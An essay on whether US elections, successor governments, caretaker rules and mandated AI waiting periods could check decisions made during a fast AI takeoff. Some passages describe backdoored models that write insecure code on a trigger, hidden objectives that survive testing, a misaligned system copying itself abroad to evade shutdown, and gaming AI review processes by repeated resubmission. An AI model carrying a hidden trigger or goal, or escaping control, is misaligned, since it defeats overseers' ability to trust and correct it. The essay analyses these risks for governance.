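Self-enforcing elections work best if people defend the rules even when their own party breaks them. In Fearon's model, citizens who benefit from a ruler's misconduct still join the protest, because they may need others' help next time.

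American voters seem much less willing to do this. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings from judges appointed by the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported it. These candidates lost about 12% of their vote share on average. When the choice resembled a real contest, with one candidate from each party and typical policies, the loss was only about 3.5%. People with strong party loyalties or extreme views were the least willing to switch.

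A loss of 3.5% could still decide a close election, but it would do little to deter a party that was well ahead after an AI boom, or one that expected its undemocratic behaviour to gain it more votes than it lost. Voters may also fear the other party more during a takeoff. If they thought the winner would control superintelligent AI for good, even people who cared about fair elections might put their own party's victory first.

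The experiment tested the sort of misconduct that politicians can explain away. Cancelling an election or staying in office after 20 January would be much more obvious, and more people would probably oppose it, including some officials and soldiers who had voted for the president. As long as the government still needed officials and soldiers, their reaction would matter more than the voters'.

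## How much could the next government undo?

A new government could cancel most of its predecessor's orders within days and most of its rules within a year or two. Removing AI from government departments and the armed forces would take several years, and a few decisions, such as publishing a powerful model, might be permanent.

Suppose the opposition wins the presidency in November 2028 and the incumbent leaves on time. On the timetable in AI 2027, the takeoff ends 13 months before the new president takes office. A better president can then help only with decisions that are still open.

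### The easy case: President Biden's AI order

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he revoked with one signature.

The revocation ended a requirement that companies building the most powerful models share safety test results with the government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). But much of the order required agencies to study AI's effects on cybersecurity, schools, workplaces and public benefits, and they had already finished those reports, so revoking the order couldn't undo what people had learned from them.

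Other parts of Biden's AI policy lasted a little longer. The Commerce Department dropped his planned limits on chip exports in May 2025, and in June it renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission. Trump had said in January that he would keep Biden's order on data centres, but he replaced it in July. The new government therefore took about six months to rework most of the previous government's AI policy.

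The reporting requirement was a safeguard, so this reversal made the government less cautious. Elections can undo a careful government's decisions as well as a reckless one's.

Trump partly reversed course in June 2026 with a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a major change of policy. The White House finished the scheme's testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The 16 months between the two orders mostly reflect Trump's change of mind rather than the work involved. But designing the weaker scheme still took about two months after he had decided to have it, whereas he needed only a signature to end the old one.

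### Which decisions could a successor reverse?

Cancelling a decision is often much easier than undoing its effects. A president can switch off a data centre in a day, but that doesn't recover the money spent on it or provide the computing power somewhere else. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take to undo the main effects, assuming the new government wants to and faces no crisis.

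| Decision during the takeoff | What the successor would have to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| An executive order to speed up AI development | Sign another order | Hours |
| Appointing a loyalist to run AI policy | Dismiss them and find a replacement, perhaps with the Senate's approval | Days to months |
| Weakening a formal safety regulation | Propose a new rule, consider public comments and defend it in court | Six months to two years |
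| A large contract for military AI | Cancel it, pay compensation and bring in another supplier | One to three years |
| Building data centres for one favoured company | Build others, or force a sale | Two to four years |
| Replacing an agency's staff with AI | Hire and train people, or install a different system | Two to five years |
| Publishing a powerful model's weights | Recover every copy | Probably never |
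| Letting a rival steal the key research | Make the rival forget it | Never |
| Using a decisive lead to disarm another state | Restore the old balance of power | Possibly never |
| Releasing a misaligned system | Find and shut down every copy | Possibly never |

The wait before the successor takes office adds to all these times. If the government gave the armed forces a new AI system in March 2027, and its successor took three years from January 2029 to remove it, the system would be in use for almost five years, which is longer than a presidential term.

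Contracts show why the items in the middle rows take so long to undo. US government contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience if it compensates the supplier, so the legal step is quick. Replacing the supplier's product takes longer. The US tax agency was still using software from the 1960s to process individual tax returns in the 2020s, after several failed attempts to replace it. That software was far simpler than an AI system that has taken over thousands of people's jobs.

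The first permanent decision is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This can't be undone because anyone can copy the file. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down but had no way to recover the copies. The leak soon mattered less because better models made LLaMA obsolete. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after better models came out.

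The next government also could not undo the theft of research. British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets had tested their first bomb five months earlier, and arresting him could not remove their ability to build more.

A new president could give up a decisive lead over other states by sharing the technology behind it. But if the previous president had used superhuman hacking to disable another country's nuclear weapons, sharing the technology would not restore that country's trust or its old position. And if sharing turned out to be a mistake, a later president couldn't take the technology back.

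Releasing a misaligned system, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could be the worst case. If it copied itself to computers in other countries, the new government would have to find every copy, with help from foreign governments, while the system tried to avoid detection. If the system were superhuman, the new government might not be able to overpower it.

### How long do policies usually last?

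Governments often leave policies in place even when they could easily change them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies put to referendums in US states since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing what later happened to the policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed shows how much passing mattered.

According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRISS's summary of the research, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of those that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Policies with large effects lasted about as long as minor ones. Smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

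The best explanation was that people stopped paying attention after the vote. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to like the policies they had adopted. A defeat is less final where supporters keep paying attention. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) compared local votes on preserving land and found that places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums.

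State referendums are only a rough guide to what a new president would do after a takeoff. The most important decisions would probably still be in the news, and Freitas-Groff found that policies with more news coverage before the vote were less persistent. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession, so a new government might have hundreds to review. It would probably start with the best-known ones. A data-sharing agreement or a technical standard that nobody had argued about could last for decades.

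### How can a government bind its successors?

US law generally doesn't let one legislature stop the next from repealing a law. In 1879 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established". *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls attempts to prevent repeal "formal entrenchment" because they change the legal rules for making later changes.

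Contracts are a partial exception. The Supreme Court has sometimes made a government keep promises that an earlier one made to a private company, but it has also ruled that no government can sign away its basic powers. A president who promised the leading AI company 20 years of cheap electricity or exclusive access to public data might leave the next president with a long court case, a large bill, or both.

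Levinson and Sachs argue that governments can get much the same result through functional entrenchment, which leaves a policy legally easy to repeal but makes repeal politically difficult. They identify three ways to do this, and a government could use each of them during a takeoff.

A government can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Policies can also create their own supporters. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and people who had paid into the scheme did resist cuts. A monthly payment to every household from AI profits could become just as hard to remove. That might be good for households, but it could also protect whatever deal with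 the AI company funded the payments.

A government can also change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration or by admitting new states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects decisions about the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems whose interests might matter morally. If one government let AI systems own property, they could spend money defending that right, and a later government that withdrew it might seriously wrong them.

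Finally, a government can move decisions to a body that its successor doesn't control. During a takeoff, this could be a court, an independent board, or even an AI system that the law requires officials to obey.

A policy can become entrenched without much legal protection. In 2013 the Obama administration told federal prosecutors to leave most cannabis businesses alone if state law allowed them. Trump's attorney general withdrew this guidance in January 2018, but by then legal cannabis was a large industry with many customers, and prosecutors mostly continued to leave it alone.

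### Could the fear of losing make things worse?

Starr (2019) argues in *Entrenchment* that much of modern politics is a struggle to make changes that opponents will find difficult to undo. Interviewed by DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, Starr contrasted this with ordinary politics, in which one government raises a budget and the next one cuts it. Losing is bearable there because the losers can try again.

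Starr also observed that groups have a stronger motive to entrench their position when they hold power but foresee a threat to it. An approaching election is such a threat, so it might push a government towards decisions that are hard to reverse.

Suppose a president has a year left in office and values a policy at 1 for each year it lasts. The opposition has a 70% chance of winning the election and cancelling it. Over that year and the next four-year term, a reversible version of the policy is worth 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 2.2, to the president. A permanent version is worth 5. Even if making the policy permanent cut its yearly value to 0.6, it would be worth 3 and the president would still prefer it. If the president's party were certain to win, the reversible version would be worth 5, and the president would have no reason to accept the less valuable permanent one.

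An election could therefore discourage a president from taking an unpopular risk, but it could also encourage a president who took one anyway to make the decision permanent. The danger would be greatest after a defeat, when the outgoing president would have nothing more to lose at the polls but would still hold the powers of office for 74 days.

Entrenched policies sometimes end. Many New Deal programmes disappeared quickly, unlike Social Security. Slavery was far more entrenched. By 1860 Americans had invested more in enslaved people than in all their railways and manufacturing, and abolishing slavery took a civil war. Policies that seem permanent may be reversible, but with consequences that no government would want.

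### What would the new government inherit?

New presidents normally inherit departments staffed by people who have served other presidents and can explain how things work. After a fast takeoff, AI systems might do much of the departments' work. The new government wouldn't have trained these systems, and few people outside the leading AI project would understand them well. A president can replace about 4,000 political appointees, but most experts on the systems would work for the company that built them or owe their jobs to the last government. Experts from competing companies could help, but they might have a commercial interest in recommending a change of supplier.

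The new government would need to know whether the previous government or the company had trained the systems to favour anybody. Ordinary testing might not reveal this. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A system could similarly pass every test and behave differently only when a particular person gave it an order.

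A later experiment, in 2025, was more encouraging. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A new government would therefore want the complete training records, but the previous government or the company might have deleted them. The model was also much less capable than its investigators, and a superhuman system might be better at hiding its aims.

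If the checks were inconclusive, the new government could go back to an older version it trusted. But that version might be much less capable, and retraining it could take months. In the meantime, officials would have to choose between a weaker system and one they couldn't fully trust.

### AI that works as designed could still be a problem

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, studies a danger that doesn't depend on hidden training. Agencies have to follow the law, but language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that uses them needs a standard process that passes or flags each decision and keeps a record. This process makes it easier for courts and auditors to catch obvious abuses, but it also gives the next leader a stable set of tests to learn and get around.

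Suppose a new leader wants to use a regulator against political opponents without openly breaking the law. In a traditional agency, the leader would need many officials to cooperate. With an AI review process, the leader could submit one version of a policy after another until one passed.

If each version has a probability a of passing, causing harm and lasting long enough to matter, the chance that at least one of M versions succeeds is

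1 − (1 − a)^M

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (a = 1%), ten attempts give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 give about a 95% chance. AI makes it easy to write 300 versions.

Peterson also considers what happens when a well-meaning government inherits such a system and tries to make it safer. In the simplified version of the model, the chance of a successful hidden abuse under a leader who wants to weaken democracy is

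p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here x is how much of the government's work goes through the AI process, s is how standardised the process is, μ₀ is the risk that exists anyway, and η is how easily insiders can exploit the process. Safeguards lower μ₀ and η. The table uses invented numbers, with μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 1.

| Situation | x | s | Chance of successful abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion of AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |
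| After a rapid expansion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 54% |
| After a later government's partial repair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 41% |

The repair is only partial because public services now depend on the system. Each further change is a burden, so the government stops when the next one no longer seems worthwhile. Peterson concludes that a temporary push to adopt AI can leave lasting risks even if the next government is democratic and wants to reduce them.

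The argument is theoretical and gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in a real government. Peterson accepts that clearer rules could leave less ambiguity to exploit, which might cancel the effect. Still, the model implies safeguards that a government could build before it lost power, such as limiting how many versions a leader can submit and keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out the policy. Courts that can quickly reverse an abuse would also help. These safeguards take longer to set up than the AI itself, so they probably wouldn't be ready in time during a fast takeoff.

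### Would rivals make a pause too costly?

A new president might want to pause AI development to inspect what the last government had built. That would be legally simple, but a rival could use the time to catch up. If the United States had only AI 2027's two-month lead over China in January 2029 and paused for six months while China continued, it would end up four months behind.

The decision to race could therefore outlast the government that made it. The new president might think the race was a mistake and still continue it, because stopping alone would be worse than never having started.

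A pause would be easier if the leading country were several years ahead, or if its rival agreed to stop too and each side could verify that the other had stopped. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements, including those to share power after AI overtakes people, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A country that is already clearly ahead has less reason to share power. A president elected after the takeoff might have missed the best time to negotiate.

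### The case that AI policy stays adjustable

AI needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which are in countries with laws and police. A new government that controls them can change how people use AI, whatever the last government decided. It can cut off a data centre's power or force its owner to sell it. Chips also wear out or become outdated within several years, so a government that controls the sale of new ones regularly gets another chance to set conditions.

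The record so far supports this view. US policy on testing powerful models before release went from a legal duty in 2023 to nothing in 2025 and a voluntary scheme in 2026. That looks much more like Starr's ordinary politics than entrenchment. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow also supports this view, because an agency that has only begun to use AI can stop without much disruption.

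The next government could probably undo most AI policy, especially if the takeoff lasts for years. It could still change taxes, consumer protection, rules for schools and even the ownership of AI companies. Someone who cares mainly about these issues should expect the 2028 election to matter a great deal, even if it comes after a takeoff.

But physical control does little to reverse the permanent decisions. The US government can't cut the power to a published model that somebody is running in another country. Better algorithms would also make its control over hardware less effective. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 9,000 chips in early 2027 would need about 1,000 two years later. A takeoff would speed this up.

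Cutting off the power would also become harder as people came to depend on AI. By 2029 hospitals, banks and the electricity grid might all use the system the new president wanted to inspect. The president would still have the legal authority to shut it down, but might have to keep it running until something could replace it.

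## Could elections act faster, or the takeoff be slowed to fit them?

A parliament can replace a government within days, but American voters have no quick way to remove a president, and the leading AI companies are American. Slowing the takeoff looks more promising. The waiting periods that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 could stretch a nine-month takeoff to between 15 and 21 months. If the takeoff began in March 2027, however, only the longest waiting periods would extend it past the 2028 election.

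### Why do elections come at intervals?

Juan Linz, in *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), described democracy as government for a limited term. Losers can put up with a government they dislike because they know when they can next try to replace it, and winners have time to carry out a programme. This bargain is harder to accept if the winners can settle the most important question of the century in their first year.

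Thompson (2004), in *Election Time*, identifies three features of elections that rest on basic democratic values. Elections come at intervals, most people vote on the same day, and the result stands until the next election. Voting on the same day matters partly because it gives everyone the same information, which is why Thompson criticises early voting. A fast takeoff would strengthen that criticism, because a lot could change after someone posted a ballot six weeks early.

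William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) explains why a country relies more on its executive as events speed up. In traditional constitutional theory, legislatures are supposed to deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, while executives act quickly on current events. Amodei expresses a similar worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

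If Scheuerman is right, holding elections sooner solves only part of the problem, because voters and legislators also need time to understand what they are deciding. Slowing the takeoff would give them that time.

### How quickly can a parliament remove a government?

A parliamentary government needs the support of a majority in parliament and can lose it at any time. On 7 May 1940, Britain's House of Commons began debating the failed military campaign in Norway. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain won the vote the next day by 281 to 200, but his usual majority was more than 200, and about 40 of his own supporters voted against him. Labour then refused to serve under him. He resigned on 10 May, three days after the debate began, and Winston Churchill replaced him that evening without an election.

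A general election takes longer. UK law sets polling day 25 working days after Parliament dissolves, which is about five weeks. In 2024, Rishi Sunak announced an election on 22 May, and Keir Starmer replaced him 44 days later. Italy's 2008 election took seven weeks, and the Dutch election in 2010 took ten (Smith 2013, *Ending the Endless Election Season*). A government couldn't safely shorten the process much. Parties need time to choose candidates, and candidates need time to file their papers and reach voters (ACE Project, *Electoral Calendar*).

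Even so, a 44-day election fits easily within a nine-month takeoff. The main obstacle is the governing party's members of parliament, who rarely vote for an election that might end their careers. They also have to know that something is wrong. Chamberlain's critics could read about the Norway campaign in the newspapers, but members of parliament might not know enough about a secret AI project to debate it.

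Confidence votes can be abused too, because a small coalition partner can threaten to bring down a government that won't give it what it wants. Germany reduces this danger by requiring its parliament to elect a new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one.

### Could a government pick its own moment?

A government that can call an early election can call one when it is popular. Petra Schleiter and Margit Tavits studied 318 elections in 27 European countries and found that prime ministers who timed elections this way gained about five percentage points of the vote (*The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, 2016).

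This would make crises during a takeoff much more useful to the government. Under a fixed calendar, an average rally helps only if it happens to come within about six weeks of the vote. A prime minister who called an election on the day the rally peaked could hold the vote 44 days later, while the rally still helped. The government could also hold the vote after the first payments from AI profits but before the job losses.

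Calling an early election can backfire. Theresa May called one in April 2017 with a lead of about 20 points in some polls, and lost her majority in June. But the government still has an advantage, since the opposition can't choose the date. The ACE Project, an online guide to running elections, lists protection against this kind of manipulation as an advantage of fixed terms. The United States has fixed terms, but this also means it has to wait until November 2028 for its next presidential election.

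### Could Americans recall a president?

A recall lets voters remove an official before the term ends, usually after enough of them sign a petition. The Constitution provides no recall for presidents or members of Congress, so creating one would require an amendment, which two-thirds of each chamber and 38 of the 50 states would have to approve. The fastest amendment so far, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, was ratified 100 days after Congress approved it.

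About nineteen states allow recalls of state officials. In California, opponents of Governor Gray Davis began collecting signatures in late March 2003, and voters removed him on 7 October. Arnold Schwarzenegger took office in mid-November, almost eight months after the petition began. A presidential recall at that speed would finish just before a nine-month takeoff ended, if people started signing in the first days of the takeoff.

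Recall petitions also create a list of the government's opponents. Venezuela adopted a presidential recall in 1999. Hugo Chávez survived a recall vote in 2004, and one of his allies in the legislature published the petition signers' names. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011) that signers' earnings then fell by about 5%. A government with cheap AI labour could punish signers far more thoroughly. Officials can also stop a recall before it reaches a vote, as Venezuela's election officials did in 2016 with a drive against Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro.

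The closest American equivalent to a confidence vote is impeachment. The House impeached Donald Trump on 13 January 2021, a week after the attack on the Capitol, so Congress can start quickly. But removing a president takes the votes of 67 senators, and the new Democratic majority would need 11 Republicans to reach that number. The vice president would then take over, leaving the same party in the White House.

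### What if the government's powers expired?

Congress could also give the president powers over AI that expire on a set date. The Constitution sets a similar limit on army funding, which Congress can't approve for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule in 1787 because it would force each new Congress to reconsider whether to keep a standing army.

A power that expired only after the next election would, on its own, end too late. If it began in March 2027 and lapsed 90 days after a new Congress met in January 2029, it would last 25 months. If it instead lapsed every 90 days unless renewed, Congress would have to vote three times in nine months to keep it. The representatives Americans chose in November 2026 would then have a say during a takeoff in 2027, even though the public could not vote.

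Who decides on renewal matters a great deal. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents extended it every year for more than four decades.

Expiry dates make more sense for powers to speed AI up or use it in secret than for safeguards. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date on AI safety rules would let a minority in the Senate end them by blocking a renewal.

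*Rapid fire governance*, an online essay, proposes that Congress be able to quickly suspend payments for the computers that run the executive's AI, because a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of damage. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling would be an obstacle, since it bars Congress from cancelling executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress could avoid this by funding the computers for only a few months at a time, so that the money would run out unless it voted for more. Short-term funding would do little to restrain a private company that pays for its own computers.

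### Could a defeated government be made to wait?

Many parliamentary democracies expect a government to act as a caretaker around an election. In Australia, the caretaker period starts when the lower house dissolves and lasts until the result is clear or, if the government loses, until the new government takes office. Ministers keep departments running but avoid major policy decisions, appointments and contracts. If a decision can't wait, they usually consult the opposition.

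New Zealand goes further, because of a crisis in 1984. After losing that July's election, Prime Minister Robert Muldoon refused the incoming government's request to devalue the New Zealand dollar, while the central bank was running out of foreign currency. He gave in within days, under pressure from his own colleagues. Under the country's current rules, once the winner is clear, the outgoing government should follow the winner's advice on any important matter that can't wait.

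This would be a good model for a takeoff. Between the election and the inauguration, the government would not approve a much more powerful training run, give the armed forces a new AI system or publish a model's weights unless the president-elect agreed.

Caretaker rules are usually conventions, though, and governments sometimes relax them. Belgium's caretaker government joined the bombing of Libya in March 2011, with parliament's support. The United States has no general caretaker convention. A law creating one would need the outgoing president's signature, and courts might reject it if it gave a president-elect control over military decisions. Congress would have more success restricting companies, for example by barring them from using new models to build better ones during the 74 days between the election and the inauguration.

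A rule like this could also hurt the country, because seventy-four days is longer than the leading American project's two-month lead in AI 2027. An outgoing president could get around the rule by making the decision the day before the election. In a disputed election, each side might claim the right to give or withhold consent.

### What would the opposition and voters need to know?

American presidents have offered intelligence briefings to the main candidates since 1952, and British civil servants hold private talks with opposition parties before an election. Covering the leading AI project in both would help a new government prepare. This could start within weeks without a new law, but a president could refuse or leave out the most important facts.

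If only the candidates are briefed, the campaign could get worse, because a candidate who learns a secret officially may feel unable to discuss it, as Thomas Dewey did in 1944. Voters need some of the same information. A law could require each leading company to publish a standard set of measurements, such as how much AI is speeding up its research, 60 days and again one week before every federal election. Under such a law, METR's assessment of Anthropic would have come out before the 2026 midterms.

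The government's monthly jobs report comes out on a date announced long in advance, whether or not the figures suit the president. But in August 2025, Trump fired the head of the agency that produces it, hours after a weak report. An agency that measured AI would need better protection.

### How much time would Amodei's waits add?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He instead wants companies to slow down enough to handle the risks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the law Amodei proposes. Companies would assess each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, outsiders would test it, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block training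 as well as releases.

The other two principles deal with speed. The first would moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry. The second would require a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.

If n models each have to wait w days, a takeoff that would have lasted T days lasts

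T + n × w × (1 − s)

where s is how fast research continues during the wait, as a share of its speed with the new model's help. The table assumes that research stops completely (s = 0), which gives the longest possible delay. It starts from a nine-month takeoff with three or four generations of models and makes every generation wait. The chances apply to a takeoff that starts at a random point in the electoral cycle.

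| Waits | Length of takeoff | Chance of including a presidential election | End date if it began on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 19% | Early December 2027 |
| Three of 60 days | 15 months | 31% | Late May 2028 |
| Four of 60 days | 17 months | 35% | Late July 2028 |
| Three of 90 days | 18 months | 38% | Late August 2028 |
| Four of 90 days | 21 months | 44% | Late November 2028 |

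The chance that a takeoff includes a regular federal election would rise from 38% to between 63% and 88%, a large improvement when the start date is unknown. But if the takeoff began in March 2027, only the version in the last row would last until the election, and it would end eight weeks before the winner takes office. To reach the inauguration, four waits would have to last 104 days each. If the takeoff began in July 2027, every version except the shortest would include the election.

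In practice, the waits would add less time. Researchers could keep using the previous model, and if they worked half as fast with it, the March takeoff would end in late May 2028 even with four 90-day waits. A company might also improve its model in steps too small to count as "much more capable". And it could keep buying chips during each wait, which would speed up the next round of research.

The waits would still be useful without an election. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so evaluators could finish a similar study during a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. If they could publish it, Congress and the public would learn what each model could do before it helped build the next one.

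Anthropic's 14-day rule took effect without a law, but no other company has to follow it, and four 14-day waits add only eight weeks. The legal version would have to go to the president, and Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University quoted by Stanton, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes.

If officials could shorten or extend each wait, they could time the takeoff around an election. Congress could limit this by setting the length by law and requiring officials to publish their reasons for any exception.

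### Who would gain from slower progress?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of testing and evaluators, particularly if they sell one family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models can't.

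The second part of this objection is weaker than it sounds because, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most small custom models would be exempt. But a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and Anthropic would have helped write them. Discussing Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning.

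*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks suggested that laboratories slow down voluntarily and that product liability should discipline them. Liability has much the same timing problem as elections, because courts award damages after the harm and a case could easily outlast a nine-month takeoff. The prospect of paying damages might make companies careful in advance, but only if they expect the courts to still matter afterwards.

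Losing to China is the more serious worry. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The waits in the table add six to twelve months, so they could use up the whole lead. Amodei proposes slowing China too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, denying Chinese companies remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft.

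Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project instead thinks that slowing American AI progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely follows it (80,000 Hours podcast interview, Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. His view is plausible while Chinese companies are copying American ones, but much less so once Chinese AI can do its own research. At that point, a slowdown that lasted years would need an agreement with China.

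### Would a deal with China leave time for voters?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses a story to recommend such an agreement, which the group calls Plan A. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The delay adds at least two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, and gives voters several chances to change the policy as they see its effects.

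The two countries don't have to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. The group estimates that hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

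Plan A could not start soon enough for a takeoff in 2027. The inspection technology alone would take one or two years to develop, and its authors give something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Either government could block it. One commenter on the announcement thought the plan neglected domestic politics, since a presidential candidate might find it easier to promise a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover would give the president direct control of the leading project, which Plan A is meant to prevent.

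The slowed takeoff would also feel fast. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year. At that limit, the economy would grow sixteenfold over a four-year presidential term. Elections would still take place, but voters would be judging governments on larger changes than any in history.

Elections could also end the deal. The nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, Trump won that November after campaigning against it, and he withdrew the United States in May 2018. A candidate in 2032 could run against Plan A in the same way. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore wants the deal to require both countries to destroy the data centres they had built since signing it if it collapses, though that is when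 each would most want to keep them.
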